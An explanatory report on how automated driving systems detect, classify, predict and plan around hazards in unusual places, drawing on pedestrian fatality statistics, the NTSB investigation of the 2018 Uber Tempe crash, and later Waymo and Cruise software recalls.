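# How Automated Driving Systems Handle Hazards in Unusual Places

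## What does it mean for a car to expect hazards only in certain places?

An automated driving system (ADS), such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set limits. Once it is deployed, nobody needs to watch the road. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers, brakes or accelerates while a human driver remains responsible for watching the road. Both depend on information about where things usually are: pedestrians on crosswalks, poles at the edge of the road, stopped vehicles at junctions and road works behind cones. Engineers write some of this information into rules and maps. The software's statistical models learn the rest from training data, which is recorded and labelled driving. This information makes ordinary traffic much easier to interpret, but it can also cause a system to miss a hazard, misjudge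 it or respond late when it appears somewhere unusual.

*Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) describes the car industry's scale of automation, which runs from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. At level 3 the system handles all the driving in a specific environment but may need a human to take over when it fails. At level 4 it no longer needs a human to take over in that environment, and at level 5 it isn't restricted to a specific environment. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the engineering term for the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its developer designed it for. Test cars are hard to classify, because the software may be an automated driving system in development while an employee sits behind the wheel to catch its mistakes.

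### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman crosses a four-lane city road at night, halfway between two intersections, where there is no marked crosswalk. Traffic engineers call this midblock crossing. When she steps off the far kerb, an automated car is about 90 metres away, travelling at 40 miles per hour in the lane nearest the centre line. She needs about five seconds to walk across the two oncoming lanes, and the car will reach her in the same time if neither changes speed. Hard braking on a dry road would stop the car in about 23 metres, so the software has just under four seconds to start braking. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in a similar situation as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

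The car may carry several kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour, shape and texture, which makes them good at telling a person from a post, but they need light. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and closing speed directly, in darkness and in most weather, but gives only a coarse picture of an object's shape. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points, and it supplies its own light. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 2005 desert race organised by the US military's research agency, already combined a camera, radar and lasers, as Rasouli and Tsotsos recount. Some developers today use all three kinds of sensor, and some rely on cameras alone. Many also load a high-definition map, a detailed record of lanes, kerbs, signals and crosswalks that the company prepares in advance. The map shows four lanes and no crosswalk at the point where the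 woman is walking.

The first step is detection, which means noticing an object. At 90 metres the woman is a small dim patch in the camera image and a thin cluster of lidar points. The detector gives each candidate object a position, a size and a confidence score, and the software discards candidates that score below a threshold.

Classification then labels the object as a pedestrian, a cyclist, a vehicle, or a catch-all such as "other". Later steps associate different behaviour with each label. Tracking joins successive detections of the object into a single history. One detection gives only a position, so the software needs several to estimate whether a pedestrian is walking, how fast, and towards what.

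The prediction system forecasts a crossing pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, usually as a handful of possible paths, each with a probability. She might keep walking, stop at the centre line or turn back. Her behaviour is hard to predict because, as Rasouli and Tsotsos note, crossing behaviour varies with demographics, the presence of other pedestrians, the weather, vehicle speed and congestion. They also note that pedestrians often seek eye contact with a driver before crossing, but a car with nobody at the wheel cannot return it.

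Planning chooses the vehicle's response, such as holding speed, easing off the accelerator, braking or steering around her. A planner has to balance two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to report or act on a real hazard. A false alarm is a reaction to a hazard that is not there, and it can also be dangerous because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind.

Developers increasingly train one large network to do several of these steps together. The software still has to do all five, but it is harder for an outsider to tell which one went wrong.

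### Where the expectation can sit

A contextual prior is a system's expectation of how likely an object or movement is in a given setting, before the system evaluates the evidence about that object or movement. This expectation is a number in a model or a condition in a rule, and it can be built in or learned.

Automated driving systems have had built-in expectations from the start. In the mid-1990s, according to Rasouli and Tsotsos, a Mercedes-Benz system found other cars by looking for the symmetrical pattern of their rear ends. That assumption is reasonable for following traffic on a motorway, but presumably poor for detecting a car standing sideways across the lane. Learned expectations are harder to inspect because nobody writes them down. They develop because the training images show people mostly on sidewalks and at crosswalks.

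The prior may cause the software to miss or misclassify the woman crossing midblock. The surroundings contribute to the detection score, so a faint upright shape may pass the threshold beside painted stripes but not in the middle of a dark road. Or the software may detect an object but label it a vehicle, for instance, because vehicles usually occupy traffic lanes. The developer can address either error in the perception system by adding training examples of people in the roadway, fitting another sensor, or lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms.

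Now suppose the software labels her correctly from the start. Its prediction model may have learned from thousands of people who waited for a gap in traffic where there was no crosswalk, so it may predict that she will probably stop at the centre line. Training on more night-time pictures of pedestrians would not fix this. The developer would have to change the forecasts, perhaps by always including a full crossing among the possible paths of anyone already in the road.

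A planner can also fail when the system has correctly identified a pedestrian and reasonably predicted her movement. The planner may have a rule that slows the car only near mapped crosswalks, or it may ignore any path below a set probability. If she has a one-in-ten chance of walking into the car's path, the car may then not brake until she is in front of it. Better sensors would not help, because someone still has to decide what chance of hitting a person justifies slowing down, and how fast a car should drive on a dark road before it detects any hazard.

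Crash reports often don't distinguish between these failures. "Failed to detect the pedestrian" can mean that a shape fell below the detection threshold, that the software labelled a person as something else, that it predicted the person's movement wrongly, or that the planner had all the information but didn't stop the car. Fixing one of these failures may not fix the others. Telling them apart usually requires the vehicle's internal logs, which the developer holds, so outside investigators often need the power to obtain them.

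### The agencies and the software recall

Two American agencies produce much of the public evidence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates selected transport accidents, determines their probable cause and publishes its findings. It can recommend changes to companies and governments but cannot require them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets federal safety standards for vehicles, collects crash data and investigates possible defects. It can require manufacturers to recall vehicles.

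A software safety recall is a manufacturer's formal declaration that code in its vehicles contains a safety defect or breaks a federal standard. The manufacturer must then notify NHTSA and the owners and fix the fault for free. The fix is usually a new version of the program, often sent wirelessly, so a recalled car may never visit a workshop.

NTSB reports tend to show which step failed more clearly than recall notices do, because the investigators work from the vehicle's recorded data. A recall notice may only describe what the car did wrong and note that new software corrects it.

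### Rare in the data and rare on the road

An atypical context is a setting in which a given hazard seldom appears in the training data, the map or the designers' assumptions, even if it is common on real roads. A company that gathers most of its recordings by day, on streets with sidewalks, will have few pictures of people crossing wide roads in the dark, however many people do so. It can fix this by recording more of them or by staging the scene on a test track. Ordinary driving, however, will never supply many examples of a lorry lying on its side across a motorway, so the system has to cope with something close to new. When a car hits a pedestrian crossing midblock, it is therefore fair to ask why the developer had not gathered the data, but that question has much less force when the car hits an overturned lorry.

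Most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen away from intersections. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) lists 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024, the latest year with full federal data. Of these, 73 per cent happened away from intersections, 18 per cent at intersections, and 9 per cent in places such as shoulders, medians, sidewalks and driveways. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026), a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, gives 74.6 per cent away from intersections. It uses the same federal database but sorts deaths by the location of the crash, while NHTSA sorts them by the location of the pedestrian. By the report's measure, the share has stayed between 72.9 and 76.6 per cent every year since 2015.

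NHTSA reports that 76 per cent of pedestrian deaths happened in the dark. Since 73 per cent happened away from intersections, at least about half (73 + 76 − 100 = 49 per cent) happened both in the dark and away from an intersection. Most of the deaths away from intersections are in urban areas. *Safety*, a statistics page of the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center, shows that 59.8 per cent of all US pedestrian deaths from 2018 to 2022 were urban and away from intersections. Expecting pedestrians mainly at intersections fits older people better than younger adults. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, reports in *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) that 40 per cent of the pedestrians aged 70 and over who died were at intersections, against 23 per cent of those aged 20 to 69.

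The intersection figure is only a rough estimate of the share of deaths outside crosswalks, because NHTSA breaks the deaths down by intersection and not by crosswalk. Under the usual American legal definition, an intersection can have a crosswalk without painted lines, but a midblock crosswalk must be marked. Some of the 73 per cent may therefore have died on marked crosswalks, and some of the people killed at intersections may have been outside the crosswalk.

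English police record whether a pedestrian was on a crossing when hit. *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles*, a study of police data from 2005 to 2015, includes for comparison 57,594 pedestrians killed or seriously injured by motor vehicles. Of these, 13 per cent were on a pedestrian crossing, 9 per cent were crossing within 50 metres of one, and 49 per cent were crossing somewhere else. The data are old and combine deaths with serious injuries, so the percentages do not translate directly to the United States, but the pattern is similar.

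Freeways show most clearly how a design assumption can differ from what happens on the road. The law generally bars pedestrians from freeways, so a developer could easily describe a freeway ODD as one without people on foot. But Jackson and colleagues count 1,162 pedestrian deaths on interstates, freeways and expressways in 2024, or 16.6 per cent of pedestrian deaths where the road type was known. The victims of such crashes include motorists who have left a stranded car, construction workers, first responders and tow-truck drivers.

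Human drivers also expect hazards in certain places. NHTSA advises pedestrians to cross at crosswalks or intersections because "this is where drivers expect pedestrians", and it also tells drivers to "look for pedestrians everywhere". People were driving in nearly all the crashes behind these statistics, so the numbers show where the hazard is but don't measure how well an ADS handles it.

Death counts are also a poor guide to how often people cross midblock, because deaths are concentrated where vehicles are fast. Jackson and colleagues report that in recent years 1.1 per cent of pedestrian crashes with a turning vehicle were fatal, compared with 11.9 per cent when the vehicle was not turning and 56.7 per cent when the pedestrian was crossing an expressway. A count of deaths will therefore give more weight to wide, fast roads than a count of crossings would. NHTSA's *Pedestrian Safety* cites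 a study of places where fatal crashes cluster, which found that 70 per cent had five or more lanes to cross and 75 per cent had speed limits of 30 miles per hour or higher. According to the same guide, the United States has no consistent, systematically collected measure of how much people walk, so nobody can tell from national data whether one pedestrian in five or one in fifty crosses like the woman in the example. A robotaxi company could count such crossings in its own recordings, at least for the streets it serves.

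## Why did Uber's test car fail to recognise a pedestrian in Tempe?

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave the car's recorded data to the NTSB, so investigators could reconstruct moment by moment what the software computed about her. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software never labelled her as a pedestrian, and it predicted only 1.2 seconds before impact that she would be in the car's path.

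Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own experimental ADS, including a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber allowed the car to drive itself only on routes the company had already mapped, at up to 45 miles per hour, by day or night. An employee, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, sat at the wheel.

Herzberg was walking east from a wide landscaped median. She had to cross the start of two left-turn lanes and then two through lanes. The car was in the right-hand through lane. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet to the north, and the next was 2,700 feet to the south. The road was dry and had street lighting.

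### What the software computed

The table follows the NTSB's timeline. Each label and forecast applies until the next one replaces it. The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds because it was preparing to turn right at the next intersection.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path; not in the car's way |
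| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternates between static and along the left through lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, next to the car |
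| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane and fully in its way; too late to steer around her; software starts to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Still in the car's way; suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None recorded | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

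The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

The software predicted an object's path from where it had already been and from a goal, which was based on what objects with that label typically do in that place. It generally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along the lane with the traffic, and it could give a bicycle the same goal. These goals are contextual priors written as rules, and they are usually right.

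When the software changed Herzberg's label, it discarded her tracking history. With only one position to work from, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as static and ignored them unless they were already directly in the car's path.

A forecast that simply continued the pedestrian's motion would have put her in front of the car. According to the NTSB, she was at the near edge of the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and the lidar detected her partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later. The left through lane is 13.6 feet wide, so she was crossing it at a brisk walk of roughly 1.7 metres per second.

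The discarded history explains only part of the failure. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so the software could build up about a second of new history, but it kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. The NTSB cautions that the predictions depended on more factors than its timeline lists. Still, the software seems to have given more weight to the typical goal of a bicycle than to a second of evidence that this one was moving sideways.

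### Could the car see jaywalkers?

News coverage often reduced the crash to a single flaw, that the car could not see jaywalkers (people who cross a road illegally). Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers* made this claim in its headline. Streetsblog's *Uber’s Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) reported that the car "was not programmed to identify pedestrians outside of a crosswalk". According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk.

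The car's radar and lidar both detected Herzberg more than five seconds before impact. The NTSB explains that the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but could still predict a midblock crossing from their measured velocity. It could do this only if it detected them continuously and kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The reporters had a basis for what they wrote. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, released before the agency's final report, states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The final report repeats both points almost word for word. Read literally, they mean that her location caused the wrong label. But the final report also describes classification as combining lidar, radar and camera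 data, without mentioning crosswalks, and its analysis attributes the wrong label to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

The published evidence does not show whether an expectation about crosswalks affected the label. The error could have other causes. Herzberg was side-on to the car, wearing dark clothing and pushing a bicycle, and she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact.

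The software never classified her as a pedestrian, so if her location did not affect the label, the missing goal for jaywalkers did not cause the failure. The harmful assumption was that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane travel along it. Giving pedestrians a new goal would not have helped her unless the software had also labelled her correctly or kept her tracking history.

### When the car had to start braking

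Uber had limited the system's braking to a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s² (about 0.71 g) and a maximum jerk, the rate at which deceleration builds up, of 5 m/s³. The NTSB reports these limits but not how late the car could have started braking and still stopped in time under them. The following calculation is this report's own and assumes the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour (19.7 m/s).

- Braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels 19.7 × 1.4 − 5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6 = 25.3 metres.
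- It then slows from 14.8 m/s to a stop at 7 m/s², which takes another 14.8² ÷ (2 × 7) = 15.6 metres.
- The total is about 41 metres, which a car travelling at a steady 19.7 m/s covers in 2.1 seconds.

Braking therefore had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that point the software had labelled Herzberg as a bicycle staying in the next lane, so it did not brake. (The NTSB also gives a figure of 2.1 seconds, but that is how long the car would take to stop at 0.92 g, the hardest braking that police found possible on that road.) Braking slightly later might still have saved her, because a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear.

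If avoiding a collision required action beyond the system's limits, the software classed the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. The software used this time to check that the hazard was real and to calculate another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them when the second began. Uber told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms, a reasonable concern for an experimental system on a public road. Uber's test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test vehicle. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of them.

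After the one-second delay, the software applied maximum braking only if that would prevent the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the speed of the impact. The delay and this rule worked badly together, because a situation that already requires more than maximum braking will usually require even more a second later. The software would then brake hard only if the hazard had partly cleared by itself.

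When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Stopping in that distance would have taken an estimated average deceleration of 8.4 m/s², which is above Uber's limit but just below the 9.0 m/s² that police found possible. Since brakes take a moment to build up force, the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

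Removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, with the same jerk limit (the cap on how quickly braking could increase), its impact speed would have fallen from 39 miles per hour to between 30 and 35. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and the same maximum deceleration, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties. The jerk limit received far less attention than the delay, but on these figures it mattered more once the emergency had begun.

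The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that warned of collisions and braked automatically, including for pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. According to both companies, the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes could not prioritise one command over another if the two systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its system switched on. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

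Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling at about 43 miles per hour, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was meant to work. However, when Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

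### Uber knew that people crossed there

In their second week of training, Uber's operators drove on a closed course with motorised dummies as pedestrians and learned to look for people both on and off crosswalks. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman’s Factual Report* lists jaywalkers among the training scenarios, along with cyclists, animals and drivers who break the rules.

Operators also encountered jaywalkers while the car was driving itself, "routinely" according to one passage of the NTSB's final report and "occasionally" according to another. Uber's vehicles had driven this test route about 50,000 times. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along roughly 500 feet of the avenue on one day in June 2018. A nearby musical event probably raised the count, and the figures do not show how many people crossed the road. But that stretch had no sidewalk,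 and the median had an X-shaped area of red brick that looked like a footpath, although signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk.

The NTSB concluded that midblock crossings "should be an anticipated safety risk when testing in urban environments". Uber's cars had driven the route so many times that the company presumably had recordings of people crossing midblock. Such a crossing was atypical only under the software's assumption that pedestrians had no reason to cross there.

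In another of the 37 earlier incidents, a test vehicle hit a post marking the edge of a bicycle lane. The post had bent over and partly blocked the vehicle's own lane. The NTSB does not explain which step of the software failed in that case.

Uber therefore relied on the operator to avoid hitting jaywalkers. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record how the system behaved. It then gave both jobs to one person, who recorded events on a tablet. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two safety drivers.

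### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. By then it had changed most of the rules described above. The software could now give a pedestrian the goal of crossing midblock, and it kept an object's tracking history when the label changed. It no longer suppressed braking in an emergency, and it would brake hard even if that would only reduce the force of a collision. Uber also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and left Volvo's automatic braking on after changing its own radar frequencies. It put a second person back in the car and fitted a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road.

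The NTSB asked Uber what difference the technical changes would have made in Tempe. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that the new version labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact. The software also predicted that she would cross the car's path, and it would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, almost twice as early as necessary by the calculation above.

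This result suggests that the sensors had collected enough information and that the March software misinterpreted it. But Uber ran the simulation itself, months after the crash, on the one case its engineers had most reason to get right. The September version also included changes that the NTSB does not describe, so the test cannot show whether the new goal, the retained history or better classification made the difference. A fairer test would have used many midblock crossings that the engineers had not studied.

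The evidence on false alarms is similarly limited. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it stopped suppressing braking, but it was testing at up to 25 miles per hour at the time, compared with 45 in Tempe. At 45 miles per hour, the software has to react to objects that are farther away and harder to identify, and a needless stop is more dangerous.

### What the NTSB blamed

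The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and did not look up until about one second before it. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

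The agency found that Uber contributed to the crash by inadequately assessing safety risks, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed these failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It also listed the Arizona transportation department's "insufficient oversight" of testing as a contributing factor. Five of its six recommendations were directed to government bodies and their association.

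The NTSB listed the software's errors in its findings but did not name them in its statement of probable cause. It reasoned that an experimental system will have failures, so safety depends on the protections around it. The agency's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the system and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (Transport Topics, 2019). The board adopted the findings and the probable cause without amendment, according to a summary by the law firm Eckert Seamans, *NTSB Shares Investigation Findings and Recommendations Regarding March 2018 Uber ATG Fatality* (2019).

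Marc Green objects to this ranking in *Death By Uber 4*, a human-factors analysis of the crash. He argues that the NTSB correctly described the loss of vigilance as inevitable after 72 routine trips around the test route, then inexplicably named the operator as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. His objection has force. If people predictably stop watching, a company that relies on one person watching has made a design error, and replacing that person would not correct it. The NTSB's own account of automation complacency supports Green more than its statement of probable cause does. But streaming a television show while supervising a test car goes well beyond a gradual lapse of attention, and Uber's policy prohibited it. Visual Expert reports that the operator later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment, and Streetsblog reported that prosecutors had not charged Uber.

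The most disputed item is the last contributing factor, "the impaired pedestrian's crossing of N. Mill Avenue outside a crosswalk". Several facts support including it. Arizona law required Herzberg to use a marked crosswalk on that stretch and to give way to vehicles if she crossed outside one. The level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated impairment, and she could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, defended the decision in a concurring statement. He acknowledged that some people might see it as blaming the victim, but he believed everyone has some responsibility for their own safety.

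The NTSB could not tell whether the pedestrian failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down, which weakens the case for blaming her. It found only that her behaviour was "possibly" due to drugs. The road may also have encouraged her to cross. Streetsblog noted that pedestrians had used the spot before, and after the crash the city replaced the brick path with rocks that were hard to walk on, yet the NTSB did not list the road's design as a factor. Landsberg also weakened his own argument by calling the crash "predictable" and pointing out that most pedestrian deaths occur between intersections.

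The factor accurately describes how the crash happened, since there would have been no collision if Herzberg had waited. It is much less useful to someone designing an ADS, who cannot control whether pedestrians obey the law. Arizona also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway, including one who should not be there.

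## What have later robotaxi crashes and recalls shown?

For the Tempe crash, the NTSB had Uber's recorded data and published much of what it learned. For most later robotaxi incidents, the main public source is the manufacturer's own recall filing (a Part 573 report, after the federal rule that requires it). In five filings between December 2023, when the first collisions happened, and July 2026, Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect empty or entered "NR", for not reported. Its descriptions of the defects still give part of the cause, often indicating whether the software failed to detect a hazard, mispredicted its movement, or detected it and gave it too little weight. The filings cover only the United States, not China's large robotaxi fleets.

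### Vehicles that moved in unexpected ways

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared center turn lane, with the pickup angled into the travel lane on the right. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how a robotaxi approaching from behind in that travel lane hit the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody.

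The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it never swung into line behind the truck towing it. Waymo says its software may have predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. The software may have expected the pickup to travel in the direction it was facing, though Waymo does not say so. Waymo's description fits at least as well with the software expecting the pickup to follow the truck. To be sure of correcting the error, the developer would need to know which expectation the software had.

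Waymo called the configuration "exceptionally rare", and it probably is. But every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a scene, the next to arrive is likely to mishandle it too. These errors come in clusters, which a low average rate can hide. Waymo began releasing corrected software nine days after the two collisions and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January.

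In March 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise, the General Motors affiliate, ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 miles per hour after its software mispredicted the bus's movement. The bus was articulated, with two sections joined by a flexible coupling. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, explained that the car had detected both sections as the bus pulled out ahead of it, and that the software could recognise that such a bus bends. The rear section then hid the front one. The software kept forecasting the rear section's movement from the predicted path of the hidden front section, so the car braked too late when the rear section slowed. Cruise recalled the software in 300 vehicles and corrected it.

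In Tempe, Uber's software discarded an object's history too readily. Cruise's software made nearly the opposite mistake by relying on an old forecast when its sensors were measuring something else. Software therefore needs to keep an object's history but also revise its forecast when new measurements contradict it.

### Objects the car detected but did not avoid

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

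- The pole, or a similar permanent object, stood inside the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the object a low "damage score".
- The object was in the car's intended path, for instance because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Waymo does not define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do, so that the car does not brake for every leaf and plastic bag. The software must have detected something at the pole's position to score it, so the main failure was misjudging the harm a collision would do. Waymo does not say whether the software had labelled the object as a pole, or why it gave it a low score.

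The first and last conditions suggest why nobody had caught the error earlier. Most poles stand behind a kerb, so a car that stays away from the kerb also misses the pole, whatever damage score the pole has. In other places, a nearby object would keep the car away. The score mattered only where neither a kerb nor another object did so, as in an alley with poles on the driveable surface. Many miles of driving past poles without hitting them would therefore have been poor evidence that the software scored them correctly.

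Waymo updated the software in all 672 vehicles to respond better to poles, and it added hard edges beside poles to the vehicles' map. The map change protects a car only from permanent objects that the company has recorded. If the software change works as intended, it should also help with poles that are missing from the map.

Waymo's vehicles also hit gates and chains, but the evidence about the cause is vaguer. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes these collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. It doesn't establish whether the system failed to notice the objects or noticed them but gave them too little weight. In May 2024, NHTSA asked the company about seven collisions with chains or gates since December 2022, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. None caused an injury.

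Waymo gives no cause for the collisions, but the barriers have features that could have contributed. A chain across a driveway is thin, and a closed gate blocks a surface that a map may show as driveable. Waymo had identified these barriers as a weakness before NHTSA opened its investigation. It finished installing new software by 26 December 2024 and recalled the old version in May 2025, covering 1,212 vehicles. Waymo wrote that the new version "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but it gave no figures.

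Flooded roads are a clearer example of poor weighing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road may slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross. Better water detection would not fix this, because the car has already detected the flooding. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent solution. These interim measures in effect made the operational design domain smaller.

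### A pedestrian under the car

In the most notorious Cruise crash, on the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing an intersection against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but still hit her at about 19 miles per hour, then stopped. It then drove forward again with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles per hour. She was seriously injured.

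Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the company's conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the technical causes, and published their findings in January 2024. Exponent found that the software was tracking the woman inaccurately at the moment of impact. The collision-detection system placed her beside the car when she was in front of it, and so classified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to respond to that kind of collision by pulling over out of traffic. Cruise's November 2023 recall filing gives the same explanation.

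Pulling over is sensible after another car has scraped a door, because a stationary robotaxi blocks the lane and may cause a second crash. But the rule was safe only if nobody was lying in front of the wheels or beneath the car, and the software did not check this well enough. According to Exponent, a side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped for good only after her body interfered with a wheel and the software detected a fault. Exponent also judged that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

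It is debatable whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting a woman whom another car had just thrown in front of it. Moving afterwards, which dragged her, was clearly a mistake. A very cautious rule would have prevented it by keeping the car still after any contact that might involve a person until someone had looked. Cruise changed the software in its 950 vehicles so that they would remain stationary in a crash like this one. It estimated that the old software might have caused a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Although that is rare for any one car, a large fleet could drive enough miles to make it a real possibility.

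Quinn Emanuel focused on what Cruise had told the authorities. It found that employees knew about the dragging by the next morning but did not point it out in meetings with regulators, relying instead on a video that did not always play properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. The episode is a reason to be cautious about every case here in which the only account comes from the developer.

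### Repeated entries into freeway work zones

Road works are common, but they can put people in a lane that the map and painted lines show as open. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists thirteen times its cars drove into freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs they had failed to recognise. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the company restricted freeway driving again.

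In Phoenix, the software failed to notice the hazard. For the Bay Area, Waymo writes that the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are different faults, since a car with the first may see the cones but cross between them to avoid something else, while a car with the second does not understand the cones. Waymo does not say how many of the seven had each fault, or what the other hazards were.

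The Phoenix closures were also planned, so information about them existed before any car reached the ramp. That makes the failure harder to excuse than a failure to handle a sudden obstruction.

Waymo first filed the recall of 3,871 vehicles on 17 June, before it could describe the remedy in detail. In an amended filing in July, it reported that the new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. The last change is useful because the software does not have to be certain. The company also improved its handling of planned closures and made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

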